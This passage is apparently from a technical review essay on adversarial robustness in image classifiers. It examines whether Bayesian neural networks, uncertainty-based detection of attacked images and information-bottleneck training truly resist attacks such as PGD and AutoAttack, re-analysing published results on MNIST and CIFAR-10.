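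The quality of the HMC samples is still open to question. To save memory, Feng and colleagues trained on 10,000 of the 60,000 MNIST images. They discarded the first 100 samples and kept the next 100, with 20 small steps per sample. A chain this short may not have come close to the true posterior. The HMC network's accuracy is also around 96 per cent in the appendix but 99.26 per cent in the main results, so the two may describe different runs. Carbone and colleagues had used longer chains, with up to 500 samples, but their networks also failed once Feng and colleagues had corrected the attack. A longer chain would therefore probably not have helped much at radius 0.3. HMC remains untested as a defence for larger networks or those trained on CIFAR-10, and Feng and colleagues list this as an open question.

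### Smaller permitted changes

An attack radius that reduces every model's accuracy to almost zero is too large to show small differences in robustness between them. If Bayesian averaging moved the decision boundary slightly further from each image, the benefit would appear only at smaller radii, where some models still classify attacked images correctly.

Feng and colleagues looked for such a benefit by repeating the attacks over a range of smaller radii. For each method they varied the width of the prior, the learning rate, the penalty on large weights and the length of training, then plotted the highest and lowest accuracies. At small radii, the results depended heavily on these choices and on the random seed. The choices made almost no difference at the largest radius, because every method failed there. They did not find a marked advantage for BNNs at any radius.

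This leaves room for a modest gain, but it would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a different learning rate. If two ordinary networks can differ substantially at a small radius because of how they were trained, then one HMC network beating one ordinary network, as in the tests by Bortolussi and colleagues, is weak evidence that the posterior helps.

The width of the prior, one of the settings that Feng and colleagues varied, plausibly affects robustness by itself. In a separate 2021 paper, Blaas and Stephen Roberts trained networks with variational inference under different priors. A narrow prior made the networks more robust by keeping the weights small, which limited how quickly the output could change with the input. It also stopped the networks from fitting the data. With a wide prior, they fitted well but were less robust. Ordinary training can make a similar trade-off by penalising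 large weights, so a gain of this kind would not depend on averaging over a posterior.

### New priors and new kinds of noise

Claims of robustness have continued since the audit. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik, 2026) proposes a family of priors that divide a fixed amount of variance per hidden unit among its incoming weights, and most weights end up close to zero. The priors are mainly intended to produce smaller networks that are easier to interpret, but the paper also reports that they resist FGSM better than a standard normal prior.

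The test used a medical dataset with 30 measurements per patient, a network with 16 hidden units and posterior samples from HMC. Arnstad and colleagues called an outcome safe if the attack changed the label in none of the sampled networks, and unsafe if it changed the label in all of them. With the best of the new priors, 76.1 per cent of outcomes were safe and 2.9 per cent unsafe, compared with 58.3 and 14.7 per cent with the normal prior. The horseshoe, an older prior that also shrinks most weights, had the same share of safe outcomes as the normal prior but the smallest share of unsafe ones, at 2.2 per cent.

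Arnstad and colleagues ran FGSM separately on each of 100 sampled networks and combined the outcomes, rather than attacking the averaged prediction. Their figures therefore measure how often individual networks resist perturbations made for them, not whether one perturbation can fool the average. FGSM also takes only a single gradient step, and function-space variational inference owed its apparent lead on CIFAR-10 to this kind of attack. The result may still reflect some real robustness, because shrinking the weights can limit how fast the output changes, as in the experiments by Blaas and Roberts. It would need to hold on images, under PGD against the averaged prediction, before it could count as evidence for BNNs as a defence on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

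Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, add noise to a network's internal signals instead of its weights, so their model is not a BNN. They were interested in why neurons in the brain respond differently to repeated presentations of the same stimulus. Their method records how an attack changes the signals in one layer, then adds random noise with the same pattern of variation to that layer. They then freeze the noisy layer and those before it, and retrain the later layers on clean images. This teaches the classifier to ignore changes to its signals in the directions that attacks tend to exploit.

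On Fashion-MNIST at radius 0.16, an undefended network had 0 per cent accuracy under AutoPGD. Noise of equal strength in every direction raised this to 4 per cent, and noise shaped by the attack raised it to 33 per cent. Under the gradient-free Square Attack, the figures were 6, 59 and 75 per cent, in the same order. Preble and colleagues also tried the method on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer, an image classifier that divides each picture into patches. Once they had chosen a suitable noise strength, shaped noise again beat the alternatives at radii of 4/255 and 8/255.

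Here too, Preble and colleagues do not mention averaging gradients over the noise, so there is no sign that the attack targeted the averaged prediction. This omission matters more than usual because the shaped noise is strongest in the directions along which attacks move the network's signals. A gradient computed from one random draw may therefore be least reliable in the directions that matter most to the attacker. Shaped noise could then outperform uniform noise of the same total strength simply because it disrupts the attack more. Averaging over draws lowered the measured robustness of all three randomised models that Croce and Hein attacked. The high scores under Square Attack don't resolve the doubt, because attacks that compare a model's outputs also work less well when the outputs are random.

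Two further attacks would help test whether shaped noise has made the later layers insensitive to fragile directions. An attacker could average over many draws of the noise at every step. Alternatively, the attacker could switch the noise off, attack the resulting deterministic network and try the images on the noisy one, which resembles the transfer attack that worked on the dropout network for cats and dogs. If it has, the network should keep some of its advantage under both attacks.

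Even in the published results, the shaped noise protects less well than adversarial training. Against PGD at radius 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST, an adversarially trained network kept 74 per cent accuracy, while the network with shaped noise kept 57 per cent. Preble and colleagues acknowledge the gap and present their method as a proof of concept.

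## Can a Bayesian model's uncertainty detect adversarial inputs?

A classifier that an attacker can fool might still be safe if it gave no answer when its uncertainty was high. Bayesian neural networks look well suited to this, because disagreement between their sampled networks should reveal any image that an attack has pushed off the data manifold, even if the designer didn't anticipate the attack. Their near-zero accuracy under PGD would also matter less, because the model would withhold its wrong answers. Li and Gal (2017) gave this idea early support in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, finding that the uncertainty of dropout networks separated adversarial images from ordinary test images.

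### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. For two classes with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit for an even split and zero for complete certainty. The entropy of a BNN's average prediction is its total uncertainty, which has two parts:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each network's prediction) + I(y; w)

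The average entropy of the individual networks is the data uncertainty. It reflects ambiguity in the image itself, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7. I(y; w) is the mutual information between the label and the weights, or how much the true label would reveal about which networks are right. This is the model uncertainty, and it is high when the networks disagree. Here is how the split works for a BNN with two sampled networks and three images:

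| Each network's probability of "horse" | Average | Total uncertainty | Data uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0.00 bits |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0.00 bits |

Total uncertainty is the same for the ambiguous image in the top row and the unfamiliar one below it, so a detector that relied on it could flag ambiguous photographs as attacks. Smith and Gal (2018) therefore argued in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that a detector should use model uncertainty.

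The bottom row is the difficult case for any such detector. If the picture shows a dog, both networks are wrong, but they agree and are confident, so neither measure is high enough to flag the input. Model uncertainty can never exceed total uncertainty, so an attacker who makes the average prediction nearly certain lowers both. Smith and Gal pointed out that ordinary attacks tend to do this as a side effect, because they raise the probability of a wrong label.

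### What an ideal model would need

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that a Bayesian model is immune to adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. The invariance condition requires the model's prediction to stay the same under every transformation that leaves the label unchanged, such as a small shift of the image. It also requires the model to classify the training images and all their transformed copies with complete certainty. The uncertainty condition requires the model's uncertainty to rise fast enough as inputs move away from those images.

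Suppose a prediction is confident when it gives one of two classes a probability above 0.9. The model's output is continuous, so each training image or transformed copy has a ball around it in which the model stays confident and correct. Outside all the balls, the uncertainty condition requires model uncertainty above H(0.1), which is 0.47 bits. Total uncertainty is at least as high, so neither class can have a probability above 0.9. The model is therefore never confidently wrong, so it has no adversarial examples under Gal and Smith's definition, which counts only confident mistakes.

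The theorem sets no minimum size for the balls. A model could satisfy it by refusing almost every image that an attacker had altered slightly, which would be safe but not very useful. The invariance condition is meant to stop the model from refusing ordinary images as well. Gal and Smith's example is a dataset of two concentric spheres, one for each class. A BNN without built-in rotation invariance is confident only near its training points and refuses the rest of each sphere. With that invariance, it needs only one training point per sphere.

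Gal and Smith found that practical networks fail the uncertainty condition, and they did not prove that any real BNN meets both conditions. They compressed MNIST digits to two numbers with a variational autoencoder, decoded a grid of points back into images and measured a dropout network's uncertainty about each one. The resulting map had holes, where the network confidently classified nonsense images far from any real digit. HMC left no holes, and combining several separately trained dropout networks filled some of them. Gal and Smith concluded that BNNs needed better approximations to the posterior.

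They also tested HMC on 5,000 artificial digits, using an iterative attack that had won a 2017 competition. At radius 0.1 the attack changed the HMC network's label 14 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random noise. For an ordinary network the figures were 52 and 3 per cent. However, the attack computed each gradient from a single network newly drawn from the posterior. Its momentum term partly makes up for this by combining gradients from successive steps, but attacking the averaged prediction would have been a stronger test.

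### Experiments in favour

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) ran each image through a dropout network 50 times and used the variance of the predictions to measure uncertainty. The Carlini–Wagner attack raised this variance for 98.5 per cent of MNIST images and 92.9 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. Feinman and colleagues then combined uncertainty with an estimate of how close an image's internal features were to those of training images with the predicted label. The combined detector had an AUC (the chance that it scores a random adversarial image higher than a random unattacked one) of 92.6 per cent on MNIST and 85.5 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They had trained the detector on examples from the same attacks it was tested on, which makes the test easier.

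One of their results was an early sign that uncertainty can fail to detect adversarial inputs. They ran an iterative version of FGSM, either stopping as soon as the label changed or continuing well past that point. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty rose for 83.4 per cent of images when the attack stopped early, but for only 4.0 per cent when it continued. The combined detector still caught most of the images from the longer attack, because its feature-based measure responded to them.

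Total uncertainty is the entropy of the model's average prediction. With two classes, it is 0.14 bits when the wrong label has an average probability of 0.02, rises to 1 bit at 0.5, and falls back to 0.14 bits at 0.98. A detector can therefore find an image that an attack has pushed just past the decision boundary, but pushing the image further can bring its uncertainty back down to the level of an ordinary image.

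In Smith and Gal's experiment with a dropout network on photographs of cats and dogs, model uncertainty detected iterative attacks with an AUC between 0.66 and 0.73. Total uncertainty had an AUC between 0.05 and 0.07, far below chance, so the network was usually more certain about attacked images than about other images. This seemed to support their argument for separating model uncertainty from total uncertainty, but they cautioned that dropout alone was not a very convincing defence.

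The coding errors that Feng and colleagues later found in this experiment could also explain the result. The unattacked set included noisy images that the code had damaged, and the network's model uncertainty about them was very low, so a detector could score well by telling them from attacked images. If they made up half of the unattacked set and always had lower uncertainty than the attacked images, a detector that could only guess between clean and attacked images would have an AUC of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. After Feng and colleagues corrected the code, detection was no better than random, and model uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. Gal and Smith had reported that using five dropout networks together raised the AUC on cats and dogs from 0.63 to 0.77, but they used the same experimental setup, so similar errors may have affected that result.

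The cleanest positive evidence comes from a much simpler problem. Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, used two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions and 1,000 training points. Their model was logistic regression on the squared coordinates, which has only 500 weights to infer. PGD searched each sphere for the point where the model was most confident in the wrong class:

| Method | Average confidence in the right class, ordinary points | Highest confidence in the wrong class |
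|---|---|---|
| Single most probable model | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Models trained on resampled data | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Gaussian fitted at the posterior's peak | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 |
| Accurate posterior sampling | 0.976 | 0.558 |
| Accurate sampling, prior suited to the symmetry | 1.000 | 0.341 |

Accurate sampling made the model unsure about the worst points, whereas the Gaussian approximation made it unsure about everything. The attack directly targeted the confidence of the averaged prediction, so the result is not just due to a badly chosen target. But the best result needed a prior based on knowledge that the weights should be nearly equal. Nobody knows the corresponding symmetries of natural photographs, and Bekasov and Murray expected the choice of prior to matter even more in deep networks.

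### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

An attacker who knows about the detector can give it the same treatment as the classifier. The BNN's entropy is a function of the pixels, so PGD can follow its gradient downwards:

minimise H( (1/M) Σₘ p(y|x + δ, wₘ) ) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker also has to keep the input misclassified, which in practice means finding a change that causes most of the sampled networks to predict the same wrong label.

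Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested the dropout detector that Feinman and colleagues had proposed. When the attack ignored the detector, the detector caught 75 per cent of the attack's images on MNIST and 95 per cent on CIFAR-10. Their first attempt to evade it merged the classifier and detector into one function, but 60 per cent of the images were still detectable. They then fixed several random dropout patterns and attacked all the resulting networks together. Each network's loss stopped falling once the attack had fooled that network by a set margin, so the search concentrated on the networks it had not yet fooled by that margin. This version succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

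The detector made the attack harder. The average l2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST, where it was close to noticeable, and about fivefold to 1.1 on CIFAR-10, where it remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten defences they tested that was "not completely broken". However, the usual l-infinity radii allow larger l2 changes, up to 8.4 on MNIST and 1.7 on CIFAR-10, although spread more evenly over the pixels. A defence can therefore force larger changes and still fail at those radii.

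A Gaussian process should be a harder target, because its uncertainty doesn't depend on a crude approximation such as dropout. *How Wrong Am I?* (Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues, 2017) found that even unoptimised uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial examples in many scenarios. *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (Grosse, Smith and colleagues, 2018) then introduced an attack on such thresholds. The attack searched for the smallest change that gave a wrong label more than 95 per cent confidence while leaving uncertainty no higher than for the original image. It succeeded every time on small two-class problems, although confidence often stopped just short of the target. Keeping uncertainty down required only slightly larger changes to the image. For telling threes from eights, the average change per pixel was 0.030, compared with 0.029 when the attack aimed only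 at confidence.

These images also fooled BNNs, which often misclassified them with high confidence and low uncertainty. But the BNNs were usually less certain when they misclassified Carlini–Wagner images made on an ordinary network. A detector that works against attacks made for ordinary networks may therefore fail against attacks made for a Bayesian model, even if that isn't the model being attacked.

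### Accuracy on the images a model agrees to classify

Feng and colleagues tested newly trained BNNs with a measure called average selective accuracy. Half the test images are clean and half are adversarial, and the model rejects the ones it is most uncertain about. Average selective accuracy is the model's accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over every rejection rate from 0 to 99 per cent.

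If half the images are attacked, and the model classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked image wrongly, accuracy starts at 50 per cent. A perfect detector rejects the attacked images first, so accuracy reaches 100 per cent once half the images are gone. The worst detector rejects the clean images first, so accuracy falls to zero at the same point. Random rejection keeps it at 50 per cent. Feng and colleagues give average accuracies of 87.5 per cent for the perfect detector and 12.5 per cent for the worst, but these figures assume that accuracy rises and falls in a straight line. After a perfect detector rejects 25 of 100 images, the model is right on 50 of the remaining 75, or 66.7 per cent, where a straight line would give 75 per cent. The correct averages are about 84.7 and 15.3 per cent.

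They tried FGSM, PGD and a two-stage attack called PGD+, which spends 40 steps reducing accuracy and another 40 reducing total uncertainty within the same radius. They also tested whether BNNs could recognise unfamiliar data, by replacing the adversarial half with images from another dataset. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST served as unfamiliar data for each other, and CIFAR-10 models saw photographs of house numbers. In that test, PGD altered only the unfamiliar images, to make the BNN more certain about them. The caption of the published results mislabels the two groups of columns, but PGD+ appears only in the group for detecting attacks, and the text's description of HMC matches the other group. These are the average selective accuracies:

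| Dataset and method | Detecting attacks: FGSM | Detecting attacks: PGD | Detecting attacks: PGD+ | Unfamiliar data, unaltered | Unfamiliar data, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 83.9 | 47.2 |
| MNIST, Monte Carlo dropout | 83.3 | 24.6 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| MNIST, mean-field variational | 75.0 | 35.3 | 20.3 | 83.9 | 18.0 |
| MNIST, function-space variational | 88.5 | 38.8 | 17.5 | 84.1 | 15.5 |
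| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 76.2 | 47.7 | 41.3 | 77.6 | 45.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Monte Carlo dropout | 75.3 | 31.9 | 28.9 | 77.1 | 21.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, mean-field variational | 62.0 | 30.7 | 24.9 | 75.3 | 16.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, function-space variational | 69.6 | 30.9 | 24.2 | 76.8 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout | 77.0 | 22.9 | 19.7 | 77.5 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-10, mean-field variational | 82.4 | 19.8 | 19.9 | 79.2 | 15.3 |
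| CIFAR-10, function-space variational | 85.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 | 80.5 | 15.2 |

(FGSM scores can exceed 84.7 because some of the attacked images keep their correct labels.)

Uncertainty looks like a good detector under FGSM, as it did in the early experiments. PGD reverses the result in nearly every row, even though it is designed only to reduce accuracy, because its 40 steps move most images well past the decision boundary. Under PGD, the variational methods and dropout reject clean images before adversarial ones, so rejecting images at random would work better. For unfamiliar CIFAR-10 data, the scores under PGD are about the lowest possible.

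HMC on MNIST is an exception. It scored 60.2 under PGD+, which is better than random, although Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing. Almost every attacked image had fooled this network, so the score must come from real differences in uncertainty. This fits Gal and Smith's view that a closer approximation to the posterior leaves fewer holes. But the advantage is modest and may shrink under an attack with more steps or more posterior samples. HMC also fell below 50 on Fashion-MNIST and on both tests with altered unfamiliar data.

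The results on unaltered inputs show that Bayesian uncertainty can help recognise unfamiliar data. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, likewise found that Bayesian scores beat their non-Bayesian counterparts at this task, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 models trained on 5,000 images or fewer. This is a different task from resisting an attacker who tries to make unfamiliar data look familiar.

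An attacker can also push uncertainty up. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) tested a small variational BNN on MNIST digits and on unfamiliar images from notMNIST. Altering the digits raised their entropy so much that the BNN could barely tell them from the unfamiliar images. Lowering the entropy of the unfamiliar images also worked but was harder. Raising uncertainty makes the model refuse images it would have classified correctly, which matters in any system that cannot stop and wait for a person.

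### Why detection is not an easy way out

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, with unlimited computing time, any detector robust within radius ε can be used to build a classifier robust within ε/2. A detector is robust on an image if it classifies the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every version within ε. The gap between detecting an attack and classifying the attacked image correctly is therefore at most a factor of two in the radius.

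Given an altered image, the classifier runs the detector and uses its label if there is one. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the clean original is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector must have labelled it correctly.

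The search is far too slow to run on a deep network, but the result helps check claims about detectors. For example, a CIFAR-10 detector with 90 per cent robust accuracy at radius 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90 per cent at 4/255, when the best figure without extra training data was about 79 per cent at the time. Unlimited computing time might conceivably explain such a leap, but Tramèr notes that nobody knows how to turn slower computation into robustness. The evidence suggests that the main limit is a shortage of data, and the construction needs no more data than the detector did. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known.

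The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust within ε/2 gives a detector that is robust within ε, by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. This detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust. The theorem doesn't rule out a good Bayesian detector in either direction, but a BNN whose uncertainty reliably exposed attacks at 8/255 could be used to build a classifier that is robust at 4/255. A claim of such detection therefore needs evidence as strong as a claim of robust accuracy would.

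## Do they help when robustness is trained for or proved?

Most of the VIB classifiers and BNNs described so far were trained without adversarial examples, and strong attacks defeated nearly all of them. Compression or a distribution over weights might still improve a method that addresses the worst case directly, such as adversarial training or certification, which proves that no change within a given radius alters the prediction. To count as an improvement, the gain must be larger than what a researcher could get by retuning or rerunning the original method.

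### Adversarial training for a distribution over weights

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combined a variational BNN with adversarial training. Adv-BNN keeps the usual variational loss but replaces each training image with its worst permitted version:

loss = Σₙ max E[−log p(yₙ|xₙ + δₙ, w)] + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The maximum is over changes δₙ no larger than ε, and the average is over weights drawn from the approximate posterior q. Because the maximum is outside the average, the attacker must choose one change that works against the whole distribution. In practice, PGD alters each image, drawing new weights at every step, and the optimiser then adjusts the mean and standard deviation of every weight. Liu and colleagues also shrink the KL penalty when it would be too strong for a small dataset or a large network.

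Liu and colleagues had reason to expect adversarial training and random weights to complement each other. For small image changes of size up to ε, the worst-case loss is roughly the ordinary loss plus ε times the size of its gradient, so adversarial training penalises steep gradients. But it does so only at the training images, and on CIFAR-10 the gradients remain large at test images. They hoped that random weights would help the smoothness carry over to new images.

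They tested a standard convolutional network, VGG, on CIFAR-10 with PGD:

| Radius | Adversarial training | Adv-BNN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.3% | 79.7% |
| 0.015 | 58.3% | 68.7% |
| 0.035 | 31.1% | 45.4% |
| 0.055 | 15.5% | 26.9% |
| 0.07 | 10.3% | 18.6% |

At a radius of 0.035, slightly above the usual 8/255, Adv-BNN gained 14.3 points and lost almost no clean accuracy. The plain BNN gave no protection. Adversarial examples made on an undefended network did about 85 per cent as much damage to it as examples made on the BNN itself, and the same was true in the other direction. Six years later, Feng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about plain BNNs.

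### What averaging the gradients did to the gain

Liu and colleagues sampled only one network for each PGD step, arguing that the noise would cancel out over many steps. They also raised the number of steps from 20 to 1,000, and accuracy hardly changed. But accuracy can stay steady even when noise is weakening the attack, because PGD keeps only the sign of each noisy gradient.

Suppose the useful part of a pixel's gradient is a tenth as large as the noise, and each step moves the pixel by a quarter of the radius. Each step then goes the right way 54 per cent of the time, and the pixel ends up on average only about a quarter of the way to its worst permitted value, however long the attack runs. If the attacker averages 100 draws of the gradient at each step, 84 per cent of the steps go the right way and the pixel gets on average about 94 per cent of the way to that value.

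Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, repeated the test with averaged gradients. Problems in the published code ruled out CIFAR-10, so the test used STL-10, a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 training images. Each attack ran for 150 steps. Zimmermann also retuned the ordinary adversarially trained network, and trained a new Adv-BNN against the averaged attack:

| Network | Clean | Radius 0.035, one draw | Radius 0.035, averaged | Radius 0.07, one draw | Radius 0.07, averaged |
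|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN, as published | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained on averaged attacks | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

(The ordinary network has no random weights, so it needs no averaging.)

The published Adv-BNN originally led adversarial training by 10.2 points at the smaller radius and 14.1 at the larger one. Averaging removed 7.3 and 12.5 points from Adv-BNN, respectively, and retuning the ordinary network put it ahead of the published Adv-BNN by 0.3 and 2.2 points. The retrained Adv-BNN came out slightly ahead, but Zimmermann attributed this to the choice of training settings and concluded that there was no strong evidence of a gain.

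In Adv-BNN's favour, the retuned network's clean accuracy fell to 53.9 per cent, from the 63.2 per cent that Liu and colleagues had reported. At radius 0.035, the published Adv-BNN is as robust as the retuned network and has six points more clean accuracy, but at 0.07 it is less robust. The averaged attack may also still be too weak, because it uses the gradient of the sampled networks' average loss, not the gradient of the loss of their average prediction. Neither paper tests whether the 14.3-point gain on CIFAR-10 holds against an attack that averages gradients.

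In *Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk*, Doan, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022) assume that adversarial training benefits BNNs and argue that a poor approximation to the posterior has limited this benefit. The posterior can have several peaks, each corresponding to a different kind of network. If training settles on only one peak, a failure known as mode collapse, the sampled networks are nearly identical. Doan and colleagues try to keep the samples spread across the peaks. They also add an information-gain term, which encourages the model to learn similar information from the clean and attacked versions of an image.

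They report an improvement of up to 20 per cent over adversarial training and Adv-BNN under PGD. How much of this is real depends on the attack. If the sampled networks differ more, the gradient of any one of them is a worse approximation to the gradient of their average, so an attack that draws one network at a time should do worse even when the average is no harder to fool. Their theoretical result concerns risk, an average loss over the data, so it does not certify robustness for any particular image.

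### Treating the attacker as uncertain

Adv-BNN is uncertain about the weights but assumes an attacker who always finds the worst change. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, put a probability distribution on the attack as well. Their "adversarial channel", p(x′|x, w), gives the probability that an attacker who knows the weights w turns the clean image x into x′. In the version that acts during training, the loss is

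loss = E[ Σₙ E[−log p(yₙ|x′ₙ, w)] ] + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

where the inner average is over attacked images and the outer one over weights. If the channel always produces the worst change, this becomes a form of adversarial training. A broader channel covers several attacks. The main version, MIX, leaves 40 per cent of the training images unattacked and divides the rest equally between one-step attacks on three different losses, with a little random noise added to every image.

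The framework also has a reactive version, which trains normally and tries to infer the clean image at test time. Arce and colleagues compared both kinds on MNIST at an l2 radius of 2:

| Model | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNN without a defence | 96% | 6% | 53% |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 60% |
| One-step attacks with added noise, half the images clean | 96% | 67% | 84% |
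| MIX | 97% | 70% | 87% |
| Attacks from a learned network, half the images clean | 96% | 60% | 83% |
| Reactive defence | 89% | 81% | 84% |

The PGD column is the stricter test, because ordinary PGD does more damage than PGD+ to every model here. Feng and colleagues designed PGD+, a two-stage attack, to defeat uncertainty-based detectors. They used the second stage to make the BNN more certain of a wrong answer, whereas Arce and colleagues use it to increase uncertainty. This is probably why PGD+ does less damage, because raising the uncertainty on an image that is already confidently misclassified moves probability back towards the other labels, including the correct one.

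MIX kept 70 per cent accuracy under PGD, compared with 14 per cent for the adversarially trained network. That network is a weak baseline, because adversarial training barely worked in these experiments. It added only eight points over no defence, and training against multi-step PGD raised accuracy only to 15 per cent. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached just 41 per cent on clean images and 5 per cent under attack. Arce and colleagues describe that set-up as unoptimised, and other researchers regularly get more than 80 per cent clean accuracy from the same architecture.

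The results were closer on a smaller CIFAR-10 network. Under PGD at an l2 radius of 2, MIX kept 79 per cent accuracy and adversarial training 73 per cent, but the undefended BNN also kept 44 per cent. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, any change within an l-infinity radius of 8/255 has an l2 size of at most 1.74, so a model that is robust at an l2 radius of 2 is also robust at 8/255. If MIX's true worst-case accuracy were 79 per cent, it would beat the best model on the RobustBench leaderboard at 8/255, which scores 73.71 per cent. Either the experiment used a different pixel scale or PGD missed many adversarial examples. Missed examples are likely, because even the undefended network kept 44 per cent accuracy.

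The reactive defence did best under PGD on MNIST, but it took about 2.5 seconds to classify an image, compared with 1.6 milliseconds for ordinary BNN inference.

Arce and colleagues also found a fault in Ye and Zhu's *Bayesian Adversarial Learning* (2018). That method alternates between sampling weights and sampling attacked data. It makes weights less probable as the loss rises, but attacked data more probable. Alternating samplers work only if both rules come from one joint distribution, and no joint probability can both fall and rise with the same loss. The algorithm may still produce useful networks, but its samples do not come from a true posterior.

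### Adding a compression term to adversarial training

For bottlenecks, the most direct test is to take an established form of adversarial training, add a compression term and measure the difference. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness*, did this with a method called HBaR. Mutual information is hard to compute, so they replaced it with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which also measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. With n images in a batch, its estimate is

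HSIC(X,Z) = trace(K_X H K_Z H) / (n − 1)²

K_X lists how similar each pair of images is, K_Z does the same for their codes, and H subtracts the averages. For a batch of two images, the formula reduces to (1 − a)(1 − b), where a is the similarity between the images and b the similarity between their codes, both from 0 to 1. If a is 0.2, HSIC is 0.72 when b is 0.1 and 0.08 when b is 0.9, so penalising HSIC(X,Z) pulls the codes together.

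The full loss is

loss = adversarial loss + λx Σⱼ HSIC(X, Zⱼ) − λy Σⱼ HSIC(Y, Zⱼ)

where Zⱼ is the output of layer j. The last term rewards codes that differ when the labels differ. For two images with the same label it is zero, so only the compression penalty acts on them. For two images with different labels, the reward pushes the codes apart. Without the reward, compression destroys the classifier: in a test without adversarial examples, it left the network with 10.03 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, the same as guessing.

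HSIC has an advantage over mutual information because it usually measures similarity in a way that depends on distance. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that a low HSIC limits how much an attacker can change the network's output. However, their bound applies to the average change over all inputs, so it does not certify any individual image. It also assumes that the inputs are normally distributed and includes an error term that is negligible only when the attack radius is very small.

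They added the term to three methods. PGD training is the standard form. TRADES also penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images, and MART gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies. Here are the CIFAR-10 results at radius 8/255, averaged over five runs:

| Network and training | Clean, without term | Clean, with term | AutoAttack, without term | AutoAttack, with term | Change under AutoAttack |
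|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD | 84.71% | 85.73% | 43.42% | 44.46% | +1.04 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 84.07% | 84.10% | 49.38% | 49.43% | +0.05 |
| ResNet-18, MART | 82.15% | 82.44% | 47.97% | 48.21% | +0.24 |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD | 86.63% | 87.91% | 47.25% | 47.60% | +0.35 |
| WideResNet-28-10, TRADES | 85.66% | 85.61% | 52.71% | 53.53% | +0.82 |
| WideResNet-28-10, MART | 85.94% | 85.52% | 45.48% | 46.99% | +1.51 |

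The change is positive in all six rows and averages about 0.7 points. Wang and colleagues report run-to-run standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.2 points. At the upper end of that range, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.13 points, so a gain needs to be about 0.25 points or more to be distinguishable from chance. Four of the six gains are clearly larger than that, one is borderline, and the sixth, at 0.05 points, could easily be chance.

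This is better evidence than any of the results for adversarially trained BNNs, because the networks were tested with AutoAttack, the baselines worked properly and the runs were repeated. But the effect is small. Switching the ResNet-18 from PGD training to TRADES adds almost 6 points, and the compression term then adds another 0.05. The variation between runs also doesn't include the effect of tuning HBaR's two extra settings, λx and λy, which give more chances to find a good combination.

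For the ResNet-18 with PGD training, a version of PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss was a stronger attack than AutoAttack. It lowered accuracy to 41.17 per cent without the term and 41.80 per cent with it, a gain of 0.63 points compared with 1.04 under AutoAttack. The largest improvement was on MNIST, where the term raised accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 0.3 from 86.62 to 91.57 per cent with PGD training, but again by only about 0.3 points with TRADES.

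### Learning from a robust teacher

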